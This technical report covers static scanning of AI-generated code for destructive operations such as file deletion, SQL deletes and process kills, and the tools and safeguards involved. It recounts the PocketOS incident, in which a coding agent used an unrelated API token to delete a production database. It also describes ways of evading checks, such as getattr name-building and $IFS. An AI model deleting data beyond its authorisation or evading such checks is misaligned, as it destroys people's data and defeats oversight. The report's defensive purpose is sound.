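# Static scanning of AI-generated code for destructive operations and their safeguards

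## What is a destructive operation, and why scan generated code for it?

A static scan examines code without running it, as compilers and security checkers have done for decades. This report covers using static scans to find places where a program written by an AI model could delete files, wipe database contents or kill running processes, and to decide what to do about them before the damage happens. The need comes mostly from coding agents, which are systems in which a language model writes code, runs commands on a developer's machine and acts on the results, often with nobody reading each step.

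A *critical operation* is a statement or command that can delete, overwrite or stop something in a way that is hard to undo. Its *target* is whatever it acts on, such as a path, a table, a set of rows or a process. A *safeguard* is code that makes a critical operation less likely to do lasting harm, such as a confirmation prompt, a backup or error handling. The scanner's *verdict* is its decision to keep a piece of code, ask a person about it, block it or revert it. To *revert* is to withdraw a code change, which does not bring back what the code deleted while it ran. To *restore* is to bring back what was deleted, which requires a copy.

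Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that tidies up a server, and gets this:

```python
import shutil, subprocess

def cleanup(log_dir, db):
    shutil.rmtree(log_dir)
    db.execute("DELETE FROM sessions")
    subprocess.run(["pkill", "-f", "worker"])
```

The function has three critical operations and no safeguards. The first call deletes the directory at `log_dir` and everything below it, without moving anything to a recycle bin. The second removes every row of the table `sessions`, because the statement has no `WHERE` clause. The third runs the Unix program `pkill`. With the option `-f`, `pkill` compares a pattern with the full command line of each process and sends a termination signal to every match.

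The code may still be good. If `log_dir` holds old logs and `sessions` holds expired logins, at worst a few people have to sign in again. But if the caller passes the path of a home directory by mistake, the same line deletes the home directory. If a developer has `worker.py` open in a text editor under the same account, the code may also kill the editor along with the workers, because the editor's command line contains "worker" too.

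### Destructive, vulnerable and malicious code

Security scanners mostly look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. In SQL injection, for example, a program pastes a visitor's text into a database query, and the visitor supplies text that changes the query. `cleanup` can destroy data without such a flaw, even when every line works as intended. Its query is a fixed string, and it passes arguments to `pkill` as a list, without a shell that could misinterpret them. An attacker could exploit it if outsiders were able to choose `log_dir`. The code isn't malicious either, since whoever asked for it wanted a tidy server.

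Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) make this distinction in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, using the term "operational safety" for unintended harm during benign, goal-directed work. Their taxonomy of coding-agent failures lists destructive operations as one of 33 risk types and puts code open to SQL injection in a different type, under security.

Their definition of a destructive operation requires that a command ran, that its effect was permanent and that nobody authorised it. A static scan cannot establish all of this, because the text of `cleanup` does not record whether anyone approved the deletion, and code that has not run has not deleted anything. The term "critical operation" therefore covers any statement that *can* do such damage, whether or not the deletion is wanted. This includes malicious code, which often relies on the same calls, and a scanner can flag `rmtree` without guessing anyone's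 motive.

### How far an operation can be undone

"Hard to undo" covers a wide range. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes for the actions of AI agents, each with a suggested policy:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing: the action changes no outside state | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent can write it back, and nobody outside has seen the change | Act, then notify |
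| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort; the class includes changes to access, credentials and availability | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing suffices: the action disclosed something, or destroyed it beyond recovery or compensation | Never act alone |

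A log or backup is not always enough to satisfy R1. An audit log that records every old value meets the first condition, but the agent may still lack permission to write those values back. If the harm is disclosure, a backup does not help.

A call's class depends on its arguments as well as its name. For example, a file-editing tool leaves the file unchanged in preview mode but rewrites it otherwise. In this scheme, each tool starts with the class of its broadest possible effect, and rules tried in order can lower that class for particular forms of the arguments. A call that matches no rule keeps the starting class, and an unrecognised call counts as R4. Waghmare and Sufi want each rule to describe a narrow safe form, and they warn against trusting the absence of an alarming keyword, since even a query that begins with `SELECT`, the SQL command for reading, may call a function that changes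 data.

The arguments matter just as much for the running example, `shutil.rmtree`. Calling it on a folder of build files is compensable because the next build will recreate them, but calling it on the only copy of someone's photographs is irreversible, even though the line of code looks the same.

A call's class can also depend on what was saved beforehand. Waghmare and Sufi let an operator declare a lower class for a call if the system first saves the earlier state and confirms the save. If the confirmation fails, the original class applies. They tried this on a SQLite database with a tool that runs write queries, which they class as R4. The tool committed each update before it returned, so a later `ROLLBACK`, the SQL command that cancels an open transaction, could not undo it. When the test program had saved the old values, a reverse update restored them.

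Restoring saved state can erase work that other people have done since it was saved. In the file tests, restoring a whole-file snapshot erased a colleague's later edits every time there were any. A more careful procedure merged the versions and stopped when edits overlapped. It kept the later work, but when it stopped, the agent's mistake stayed in place for a person to fix.

Whether the `DELETE` in `cleanup` can be undone depends on similar details. If `db` is a connection with an open transaction, the program can still roll the deletion back. If the connection commits each statement immediately, the rows are lost unless a copy exists. The `pkill` call stops a service, which changes its availability and puts the call in R3 by the table's wording. A supervisor program that restarts the workers would be an argument for a lower class, although it won't recover the half-finished jobs they held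 in memory.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, arrive at a similar scale with four classes: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. Their definition of the reversible class is exact. An action *a* is reversible if there is another action *a*⁻¹ such that

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id,

that is, doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. Deletion turns up at both ends of their scale. Deleting a file is the undo step for creating one, and deleting unique data without a backup is one of their examples of an irreversible action.

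Zhai and colleagues reserve the idempotent class for actions that leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file, but their formula, exec(*a*) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ exec(*a*), requires only that doing an action twice has the same effect as doing it once. `DELETE FROM sessions` also satisfies the formula, because after the first run deletes every row, a second run finds none to remove (assuming no new logins in between). A scanner that treated every action satisfying the formula as safe would let this deletion through.

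There isn't much evidence yet on how reliably people can apply such labels. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools with AI assistance, and one of the two then rated 148 of them, mostly by approving AI suggestions in batches. His ratings matched the draft on 75 and were higher on 67. They acknowledge that this doesn't test accuracy, and there was no independent second rater. They also classify the tools that agents call, and don't claim to have classified arbitrary scripts or SQL. The classes are useful for saying precisely what "undo" would require, but a scanner can't yet use them as a lookup table.

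### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described how in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the live system. It hit a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent needed an API token, a key that lets a program send commands to the provider, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.

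The deletion was a single web request. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, shows the request, a `curl` command containing the token, the instruction `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. The outage that followed lasted more than 30 hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026).

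Several safeguards that might have stopped the deletion were missing. The request needed no confirmation. Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours so customers could change their minds, but the API deleted them immediately and offered no undo. Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, as Railway's documentation warns. The token was made for managing domains, but it could delete a production database. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

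PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Jacobs reported in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) that the data from the months in between was permanently lost. Then on 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab also says the customer has everything back. He mentions off-site disaster backups that Railway keeps for all customers, but does not explicitly say the data came from them.

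Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay. In the terms of the table above, Crane had every reason to think the call was irreversible, but it turned out to be hard to recover from. Within days Railway had made such a call restorable, though the text of the request would be the same in all three cases.

A static scan could have caught the command only with a rule for that particular instruction. The command contains no `rm` and no SQL, and the volume's identifier is an opaque string that doesn't show whether the volume belongs to staging or production. A scanner that flagged every `volumeDelete` for a person to confirm would have been enough, provided that it sat between the agent and the command line. As far as either account shows, the request was never in a source file that someone might have reviewed.

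### What the failure reports add

One incident doesn't show how common such losses are. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. GitHub issues (entries in a project's public problem tracker) made up 205 of the reports, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the full set, and reviewed its labels.

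Confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack appeared in 207 of the reports. Where the type of operation was known, 44% of these cases involved writing, mostly over something that already existed, 39% involved deletion, and 17% were leaks of secrets. A scanner whose rules cover only deletion commands therefore misses the largest group. Overwriting is also harder to spot than deletion because it looks like ordinary saving. In Python, for example, `open(path, "w")` empties an existing file as soon as it runs. Among the cases where recovery could be judged, 40% involved an irreversible total or partial loss, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair.

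In some of the reports, an agent ran the right command on the wrong target. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`. On Unix systems, an unquoted tilde stands for the user's home directory, so the agent deleted the home directory instead.

Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 GitHub issues from the repositories of 13 AI coding systems. They used a vote among three language models to select 789 as describing safety failures, and three people then read those and confirmed 547. Of these, 134 (about a quarter) involved destructive operations and 170 involved data loss. An issue could have several labels, so the two counts may overlap. None of the 185 research papers they reviewed for comparison dealt with destructive operations of this kind.

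A scanner that looks for calls like those in `cleanup` would miss some of the 134. In one, an agent removed 3,421 lines of working code while editing. Such an edit may not involve a deletion command, but the loss would show up as a very large number of removed lines in the change.

Neither study lets us estimate how likely a given piece of generated code is to destroy something. People report failures but don't file issues when an `rmtree` removes the right directory, so the percentages describe only the mix of reported failures, and the total number of runs is unknown. Both samples also draw on GitHub issues about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so adding the counts together could count some incidents twice. The studies do show that these losses recur across many products during ordinary work.

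### When a scan can run

The earliest time to scan is right after the model writes the code. The code has not run yet and a line is easy to change, but the scanner often has little information to work with. At that point `log_dir` is only a parameter, and its value could be any path on the machine.

A scan can also run when a change is merged into the project's shared code. The scanner can then check the whole change and the surrounding program, which may include the call to `cleanup` and the path passed to it. Software teams routinely review changes at this stage, and they can revert a bad change after merging it. But agents also run many commands that never become part of any project, apparently including the PocketOS request.

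The remaining option is to scan just before a command executes. The harness, the program that carries out an agent's commands, can compare each command with a list of patterns and then allow it, refuse it or ask the user. Zhong and colleagues found that the built-in lists in six popular coding agents ranged from no rules in Cursor to about 150 in Claude Code. By this stage the shell command has its actual arguments, which is an advantage over the earlier scans. But this kind of filter checks the command line, which may show little of what will run. If the agent saves the running example in a file along with a line that calls it, the filter receives `python cleanup.py` and can't detect `rmtree`, `DELETE` or `pkill` unless the scanner also opens the file.

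## How does a scanner read code without running it?

Some static scanners only search for a name, while others do something close to a mathematical proof. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes tools that look for any use of an outdated function and tools that verify that code follows a communication protocol. A scanner for destructive operations falls between these two kinds, because it has to find each critical operation and, where possible, work out its target.

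### Text patterns

The simplest scanner treats a program as a string of characters. Its pattern rules are usually *regular expressions*, a compact notation for describing text. The running example, `cleanup`, needs three:

```
shutil\.rmtree\(
DELETE\s+FROM\s+\w+
\bpkill\b
```

The backslashes in the first line mean that the dot and the bracket stand for themselves. `\s+` matches a run of spaces or line breaks, `\w+` matches a run of letters, digits and underscores, and `\b` marks the edge of a word.

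Each expression matches one of the three critical operations. The second also matches a deletion with a `WHERE` clause, because the expression ends at the table name. The third matches the word `pkill` anywhere, including in a help message. A stricter version, `subprocess\.run\(\["pkill"`, would skip the help message but miss the same call written with single quotes.

Text patterns give false alarms because they treat comments like any other text. This note deletes nothing, but it sets off the first rule:

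```python
# Don't call shutil.rmtree(log_dir) here, the auditors need the logs.
```

An ordinary change of import style can make a text search miss a deletion. If the program begins with `from shutil import rmtree`, the deletion becomes `rmtree(log_dir)`, and the text `shutil.rmtree(` no longer occurs. Shortening the pattern to `rmtree\(` would fix that, but it would also match a project's own `safe_rmtree(`, which might only move files to a recycle bin. The shorter pattern would still miss `remove_dir(log_dir)` in a program that uses `from shutil import rmtree as remove_dir`.

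TrueFoundry, a company whose gateway software sits between applications and language models, documents a scanner that works this way. Its Code Safety Linter checks model responses against a table of regular expressions, including these:

| Rule | Text it looks for | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive deletion in Python | `shutil.rmtree(` | High |
| File deletion in Python | `unlink(` | Medium |
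| Running another program | `subprocess.run(` | High |
| Recursive forced deletion in a shell | `rm -rf` | Critical |
| Deleting rows in SQL | `DELETE FROM table;` | High |
| Deleting a table in SQL | `DROP TABLE` | Critical |

The `rmtree` call is enough for the linter to flag `cleanup`. The linter would also flag the `pkill` line, but only because that line runs another program. The table has no rule for killing processes, and `subprocess.run(["ls"])` would get the same finding. The `DELETE` statement may or may not match, because the documented pattern ends in a semicolon and the statement doesn't.

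The table also has gaps in everyday Python. It lists `unlink(` but not `os.remove(`, which does the same thing to a file. It has no rule for opening a file in a mode that empties it, although overwriting was the largest group in the failure reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. The `unlink(` pattern would also match a web application's `account.unlink(device)`, which may not delete a file. TrueFoundry warns that its patterns match exact syntax and can miss obfuscated code, but none of these examples is obfuscated.

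### Syntax trees

A parser turns the text of a program into a *syntax tree*, a structure in which a call, its arguments and a quoted string are different kinds of object. It first splits the text into tokens such as names, brackets and strings, and then groups them according to the grammar of the language. For the first operation in `cleanup`, Python's own parser produces roughly this:

```
Call
  function: Attribute
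    object: Name "shutil"
    attribute: "rmtree"
  arguments: Name "log_dir"
```

A rule can now match calls to `shutil.rmtree`. The comment about the auditors no longer matches, because Python's parser drops comments. If the same words were in quotation marks, the tree would contain one string and no call. Spacing and line breaks no longer affect the match either.

To recognize renamed imports, the scanner uses the import statements to build a table that maps each local name to its full name. For example, `from shutil import rmtree as remove_dir` gives the entry `remove_dir` → `shutil.rmtree`. The scanner then looks up the name in every call before comparing it with a rule. Semgrep, a widely used code scanner, does this automatically. Its patterns look like code, with `...` standing for anything the rule's writer doesn't need to specify, so `shutil.rmtree(...)` means a call with any arguments.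 According to Semgrep's *Rule pattern syntax*, a pattern written with a function's full name also matches calls through an alias or a submodule import.

False alarms remain, because the tree contains the name of the target and not its value. Many programs create a temporary folder, work in it and delete it at the end:

```python
work = tempfile.mkdtemp()
build_report(work)
shutil.rmtree(work)
```

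The last line makes the same kind of call as the deletion in `cleanup`, but it deletes a folder that did not exist two lines earlier. A rule that matches only the call will flag both.

A scanner can miss a function that the code passes as an argument instead of calling directly. To delete several folders in parallel, a programmer might write `pool.map(shutil.rmtree, old_dirs)`. The syntax tree contains a call to `pool.map`, with `shutil.rmtree` as an argument, so a rule that matches calls to `shutil.rmtree` doesn't fire. A rule that matches every mention of the name would catch it.

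Syntax trees also require code that parses. If a model's answer breaks off halfway or mixes prose with code fragments, the parser may produce no tree, but a text pattern still works. KodeAgent, a framework for agents that write and run Python, rejects any code that fails to parse. The scanner in KodeAgent's *Code Security* then uses rules to check the tree for calls such as `os.remove` and `subprocess.run`.

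KodeAgent also checks imports against a short list of approved modules. The default list has seven entries, including `re` and `json`. `cleanup` fails at its first line because it imports `shutil` and `subprocess`, which are not on the list. With an approved list, nobody needs to think of every dangerous module in advance. But Python's `open` needs no import and is not among the built-in functions KodeAgent blocks, so code that overwrites a file would pass this check.

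Obfuscation can bypass the same guide's tree-based rules, although the guide claims it cannot. If a developer has approved the `os` module, `getattr(os, "re" + "move")(path)` builds the function's name while the program runs, so the tree contains no call to `os.remove`. The guide's disclaimer is more accurate, since it calls the features basic and tells readers not to rely on them alone.

### Data-flow analysis

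To find out what `log_dir` can be, a scanner needs *data-flow analysis*, which traces the values that can reach a given point in a program. The simplest form is constant propagation, which follows fixed values such as strings and numbers. Suppose the project also contains these lines:

```python
LOG_DIR = "/var/log/myapp"
cleanup(LOG_DIR, db)
```

The analysis records the string assigned to `LOG_DIR`, checks that no other line changes it before the call, and carries it into the function through the parameter `log_dir`. A rule can then test the path as if the programmer had typed `shutil.rmtree("/var/log/myapp")`.

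In the textbook version, the analysis keeps one entry for each variable at each point in the program. The entry is ⊥ if no value has arrived yet, a constant *c* if the variable must hold *c*, and ⊤ if the value may vary. Where two branches of the program meet, the analysis joins their entries:

⊥ ⊔ *x* = *x*,  *c* ⊔ *c* = *c*,  *c* ⊔ *d* = ⊤ if *c* ≠ *d*,  *x* ⊔ ⊤ = ⊤.

For a loop, the scanner repeats the calculation until no entry changes. Each entry can only move from ⊥ towards ⊤, so it changes at most twice and the process has to end.

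For deletions, this loses useful information. If one branch sets a path to `/tmp/a` and the other sets it to `/tmp/b`, the join is ⊤, even though both folders may be fine to delete. A scanner can instead keep a small set of possible constants and check each one. When the path comes from a command-line argument or user input, the result is ⊤ with either method.

Some tools trace further than others. According to Semgrep's *Constant propagation*, the paid platform traces across functions and files, while the free Community Edition traces only within a single file. If `cleanup` is in one file and its caller is in another, the free edition can't connect the two.

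Semgrep also doesn't treat a value as constant if other code might change it. Its documentation gives a Java example in which a rule misses a string because the variable holding it is public, so another class could have changed it. Marking the variable `private` or `final` makes the rule match. A deletion rule could miss a dangerous path for the same reason, even if no code ever changes that path.

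Data-flow analysis produces false alarms of its own when it combines steps that can't happen together:

```python
target = "/var/log"
if old_only:
    target = "/var/log/myapp/old"
if old_only:
    shutil.rmtree(target)
```

The deletion runs only when `old_only` is true, and in that case `target` is the narrower folder. An analysis that treats the two conditions separately will incorrectly show that `/var/log` can also reach `rmtree`. Avoiding this error requires *path sensitivity*, which means tracking which branches belong together. Semgrep's *Dataflow analysis engine overview* lists the lack of path sensitivity as a design trade-off that keeps the analysis simple and fast.

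The same overview says that the engine does not track individual elements of arrays and other data structures. That leads to misses when a program assembles a command from parts:

```python
tools = {"list": "pgrep", "stop": "pkill"}
subprocess.run([tools[action], "-f", "worker"])
```

`pkill` sends a signal to matching processes, by default to terminate them, while `pgrep` only lists them. Since the analysis doesn't resolve `tools[action]`, a rule that looks for `subprocess.run` with `"pkill"` as its first word finds no match. The crude text pattern `\bpkill\b` finds the word in the first line, so a scanner has good reason to keep its text patterns after it gains a data-flow engine.

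An analysis can rule out misses only by treating every uncertain case as the worst case. Semgrep instead ignores what functions like `eval`, which run text as code, may do to the program's variables, and it skips language features that its engine does not support. Because of these gaps, a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code contains no destructive operations.

*Taint tracking*, another use of data flow, follows values from an untrusted source, such as a web form, to a sensitive call. Semgrep presents it mainly as a way to catch injection bugs. If the sensitive call is `rmtree`, taint tracking could show that an outsider can choose which folder gets deleted. It would not flag a developer's typo in a fixed path, since no untrusted value is involved.

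### Shell commands and SQL inside Python

Only one of the three operations in `cleanup` is fully visible in the Python syntax tree. Python parses `"DELETE FROM sessions"` as an ordinary string and the `pkill` command as a list of three strings. To do more than match text, a scanner has to extract these strings and parse them as SQL or command-line arguments.

The syntax tree search tool ast-grep can scan code in one language embedded in a file of another, which its documentation calls "language injection". The tool parses the outer file, finds the regions that contain another language, and parses each region separately. It then applies the inner language's rules to those regions. It supports JavaScript and CSS inside web pages by default. For other combinations, the user writes a rule to identify where the inner language occurs and, if necessary, supplies a parser for it.

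For `cleanup`, such a rule might treat the first argument of `execute` as SQL. That is a guess, because many kinds of object have an `execute` method and the function does not declare the type of `db`. In Java, where variables have declared types, a Semgrep rule can require the object to be of a particular class. A Semgrep rule can also capture the contents of a string and match patterns inside them, but it has to switch to a generic mode to do so, because the contents may not be valid code in the surrounding language.

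A separate SQL parser prevents mistakes that a text pattern would make inside the string. Consider a program that records what its administrators do:

```python
db.execute("INSERT INTO audit_log VALUES ('DELETE FROM sessions')")
```

The text contains a deletion command, but the statement only adds a row containing those words. An SQL parser separates the statement from the quoted value, as the Python parser did for the surrounding Python code.

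SQL is harder to scan when part of it is missing from the source code. In `db.execute(f"DELETE FROM {table}")`, Python inserts the value of `table` at run time. A scanner can put a placeholder name there and parse the result as a deletion of every row. But if `table` holds `sessions WHERE user_id = 7`, the statement deletes only that user's sessions.

Python can run a command with or without a shell. It runs the list in `cleanup` without one. With `subprocess.run("pkill -f worker; rm -rf cache", shell=True)`, a shell interprets the whole string, and the semicolon separates two commands. A scanner has to check the `shell` argument to determine whether the command needs a shell parser.

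### Normalisation before matching

The same shell command can take many forms. Programmers write `\rm` to bypass a shortcut they have defined for `rm`, and `-rf`, `-fr` and `-r -f` all mean the same thing. To avoid writing a rule for every spelling, a scanner can first rewrite the command in a standard form, a step known as normalisation. Take this command:

```
bash -c "\rm -rf 'old logs'"
```

The outer program, `bash`, only starts another shell, so the scanner keeps just the part in double quotes. It then interprets the backslash and the remaining quotes, which leaves the three words `rm`, `-rf` and `old logs`. If it had only split the text at spaces, it would have taken `old` and `logs` for two different folders.

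*CARE* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a checker for agents' shell commands built around this step. The checker applies a fixed series of rewrites without executing anything. It removes wrappers, resolves quotes and escapes, and decodes some disguised text. It keeps the original words alongside the rewritten ones so that rules can match either. In one example, a script stores `rm`, `-rf` and a path in three variables and joins them with `eval`. The checker reduces this to `rm -rf /var/log/*` before applying any rules. The rewriting is limited by design, and the paper does not claim to recover the full meaning of every command.

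Skipping this step can leave a security hole. Liu and colleagues cite a published vulnerability in Claude Code. The tool's check for read-only commands failed when an attacker used abbreviated options or the shell variable `$IFS`, which can stand in for a space.

After normalisation, CARE builds a syntax tree of the shell command and extracts the program's name, its arguments and any redirection of output to a file. If parsing fails and the command contains a high-risk word, CARE refuses the command, since a deliberately garbled command could otherwise evade the check.

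When Liu and colleagues switched off the syntax-tree layer in the version without a language model, the share of dangerous commands it caught fell only from 75.9% to 73.2%. But they tested single shell commands and left normalisation on. Comments and renamed imports, where a syntax tree helps most, are far more common in Python files.

### Speed and cost

Liu and colleagues also timed their checkers. A set of 22 regular expressions took 0.01 milliseconds per command on average. The static version of CARE, with normalisation, parsing and path checks, took 0.34 milliseconds. Checkers that sent every command to a language model averaged between 17 and 460 milliseconds on a server with powerful graphics processors. Parsing a single command is therefore more than 30 times slower than text matching, but no user would notice the difference.

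Scanning whole programs takes longer. KodeAgent reports that its security checks add roughly 100 to 200 milliseconds, but it doesn't give separate times for the tree-based rules and the language-model review that follows them. The manual for ShellCheck, a scanner for shell scripts, says users can turn off data-flow analysis if it takes too much processor time or memory on scripts of several thousand lines.

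Most of the effort goes into writing and maintaining the rules. A text pattern takes a minute to write, but a syntax-tree scanner needs a parser for every language it covers. A scanner that reads embedded code also needs a list of the functions that accept SQL or shell commands.

### What general-purpose tools look for

Most well-known scanners already have the machinery described above, but their rules mainly serve other purposes. For example, the documentation for Bandit, a scanner for Python, sorts its rules into seven groups: miscellaneous tests, misconfiguration, calls to avoid, imports to avoid, cryptography, injection, and cross-site scripting (an attack that plants code in a web page). None of the groups is for deletion, although the miscellaneous tests or the calls to avoid could still include a rule about it.

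Some of Bandit's rules cover operations in `cleanup`, but for different reasons. An older list of the rules, kept by the Linux distribution Debian, includes one about starting a program without its full path. The `pkill` line does this, and an attacker might exploit it by planting a different program named `pkill`. Writing `/usr/bin/pkill` would fix that problem, but the command would still stop the same processes.

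ShellCheck's stated goals are to point out syntax errors, code that makes a shell behave strangely, and pitfalls that could break a working script later. A few of its checks also concern deletion. SC2115 warns about `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*` because, if the variable is empty, the command deletes everything in the system's root directory. The suggested fix, `${STEAMROOT:?}`, makes the command fail instead. Another check warns about deleting system directories. ShellCheck's example is a real bug in a graphics driver, where a stray space split a path beginning with `/usr/lib` into two paths and the script deleted `/usr`.

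These checks catch deletions that probably go further than the programmer meant, but they don't assess whether anyone should delete the directory at all. Liu and colleagues make the same point about shell linters in general, which flag poor scripts but don't determine whether a command should run.

GitHub's CodeQL turns a program into a database that users can search with queries, including ones that follow data flow. People mainly use it to find security vulnerabilities, but they can write a query to find any call, including `rmtree`. Semgrep is similarly flexible, since its matching engine isn't limited to security.

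Black and colleagues recommend running more than one analyser because each has different strengths, and they note that many accept rules from their users. A team may well have to supply its own rules for deletions. In Semgrep, the one-line pattern `shutil.rmtree(...)` matches the first operation in `cleanup`.

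## How are file deletions and process kills recognised?

A scanner can find `shutil.rmtree` with one pattern, but code can destroy files in many other ways, some of which involve no word like "delete" or "remove". *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 28 policy rules, and many of the examples below come from the text of those rules.

| Family | Critical operations | Similar code that destroys nothing |
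|---|---|---|
| Shell removal | `rm -rf old/`, `find old/ -delete`, `rsync --delete` | `find old/`, `rsync -n --delete` |
| Truncation by redirection | `: > app.log`, `printf '' > app.log` | `echo done >> app.log` |
| Disk-level writes | `dd of=/dev/sda`, `mkfs.ext4 /dev/sdb1` | `wipefs /dev/sdb` without `-a` |
| Version-control resets and cleans | `git reset --hard`, `git clean -fd`, `git stash drop` | `git reset --soft`, `git clean -n` |
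| Library calls (Python) | `shutil.rmtree(p)`, `os.remove(p)`, `open(p, "w")` | `open(p, "a")` |
| Cloud storage deletion | `aws s3 rm`, `gsutil rm`, `terraform destroy` | `aws s3 rm --dryrun`, `terraform plan` |

The commands in the two columns often differ by only one option, so a rule that checks only the command's name will flag both. The scanner also has to know which argument is the target. For `rm`, every argument that isn't an option is a target. `rsync -a --delete photos/ backup/` deletes anything in the last path, `backup/`, that is missing from `photos/`, so an empty source folder empties the backup. With `find`, the order of the arguments also matters. `find logs -name "*.gz" -delete` removes compressed logs, but `find logs -delete -name "*.gz"` removes everything in `logs`, because `find` runs the deletion before the name test.

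Redirection is easy to overlook because the command in front of it may be harmless. The shell empties the file to the right of `>` before it starts the command, so `sort names.txt > names.txt` leaves an empty file. A rule for redirections has to compare the target with existing files, or at least with the files the command reads.

Git needs its own rules because it keeps some of what it appears to delete. `git reset --hard HEAD~1` drops the latest commit and discards uncommitted edits to tracked files. *The blast radius principle* (2026), a developer's essay on AI-generated commands, points out that the commit usually remains in Git's internal log for some weeks, where `git reflog` can find it. The log doesn't record uncommitted edits. `git clean -f` deletes files that Git never tracked, and Beno's texts classify it as both a permanent deletion and a discard of local changes.

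Whether a cloud storage deletion is permanent often depends on a setting that the command doesn't show. An ordinary `aws s3 rm` permanently deletes an object if the Amazon S3 bucket has versioning off, but if versioning is on, the same command hides the object behind a deletion marker and keeps the old version.

### Resolving the target

Suppose a user whose home directory is `/home/ana` runs this in `/srv/app`, with the variable `CACHE` set to `/srv/app/cache`:

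```
rm -rf ~/tmp "$CACHE"/* ../old
```

The shell replaces `~` with the home directory and `$CACHE` with its value. It then replaces the pattern ending in `*` with the matching names. Finally, the operating system interprets `../old` relative to the current directory, which gives `/srv/old`. To determine what the command deletes, a scanner has to repeat these steps in the same order without running `rm`.

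**Home paths.** The shell expands a tilde only when it is unquoted and starts a word. In `node tool.js --output-dir=~/site`, neither bash nor zsh expands it, so the program may create a folder literally named `~`. Trying to remove that folder with `rm -rf ~` causes the home-directory loss described in the first section, while `rm -rf './~'` removes only the folder. Python expands a tilde only through an explicit call, so the running example, called as `cleanup("~/logs", db)`, looks for a folder named `~` inside the current directory.

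The target of a relative path depends on the current directory, which earlier commands can change. In `cd build; rm -rf *`, the deletion runs even if `cd` fails, and it then empties the directory the shell was already in. With `&&` in place of the semicolon, the deletion runs only if `cd` succeeds. A scanner that examines `rm -rf *` alone can't tell these cases apart.

The shell expands a wildcard such as `*` into a list of names before `rm` starts, so `rm` never receives the `*`. One stray space turns `rm -rf build/*` into `rm -rf build/ *`, which deletes the build folder and everything else in the current directory except hidden files. In Python, `subprocess.run(["rm", "-rf", "*"])` runs without a shell, so `rm` looks for a file named `*`. A scan just before execution can list the actual matches, but an earlier scan has to treat `dir/*` as all the visible contents of `dir`.

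A symbolic link is a file that redirects to another path. If `cache` is a link to `/srv/shared`, `rm -rf cache` removes only the link, but `rm -rf cache/*` deletes the contents of `/srv/shared`. Python's `rmtree` raises an error if its argument is a link, but `shutil.rmtree("cache/old")` follows the link and deletes `/srv/shared/old`. This can't be detected from the text of the command, because `cache/old` looks like part of the project.

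Once it has a full path, the scanner can check whether the path lies inside the project. *The blast radius principle* describes several mistakes its writer made in this check. Testing whether the path starts with `/project` also accepts the neighbouring folder `/project-backup`. Computing the path relative to the project and rejecting anything that starts with two dots rejects a harmless file named `..cache`. If somebody passes `/` or a home directory as the project folder, nearly every path counts as inside.

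Even a correct check can go out of date, because another program may replace a folder with a link after the scanner has resolved the path and before the deletion starts. The essay calls its check a "preflight" for this reason. To close the gap, the deleting program, rather than an outside scanner, has to open each folder along the path in turn, refuse links, and delete the last name in the path relative to the folder it already holds open.

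The command checker by Liu and colleagues performs most of these steps. It expands home prefixes and workspace-relative paths, and it follows symbolic links up to a fixed depth. This requires the workspace's location and read access to information about the files. A scan run just after the model writes the code may have neither.

### A path that begins with an empty variable

By default, the shell replaces an unset variable with nothing and carries on. O'Reilly's *Deleting Files Using an Empty Variable* contrasts `rm -rf $files_to_delete`, which has no target if the variable is empty, with `rm -rf /$files_to_delete`, which then targets the root directory.

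In January 2015, users of the games platform Steam lost their files this way on Linux. Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, reduce the faulty script to two lines:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
# ... 342 more lines ...
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The first line is meant to find the folder that holds the script. `$0` is the path used to start the script, and `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it, so `/opt/steam/steam.sh` becomes `/opt/steam`. The `cd` command enters that folder and `echo` prints its name, which becomes the value of `STEAMROOT`.

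If somebody starts the script as plain `steam.sh`, there is no slash to cut. `cd` then tries to enter a folder called `steam.sh` and fails, and `&&` skips the `echo`. `STEAMROOT` ends up empty, and the last line becomes `rm -rf /*`. The version of `rm` used on most Linux systems won't delete `/` itself, but the shell has already turned `/*` into `/bin`, `/home` and so on, which `rm` does delete.

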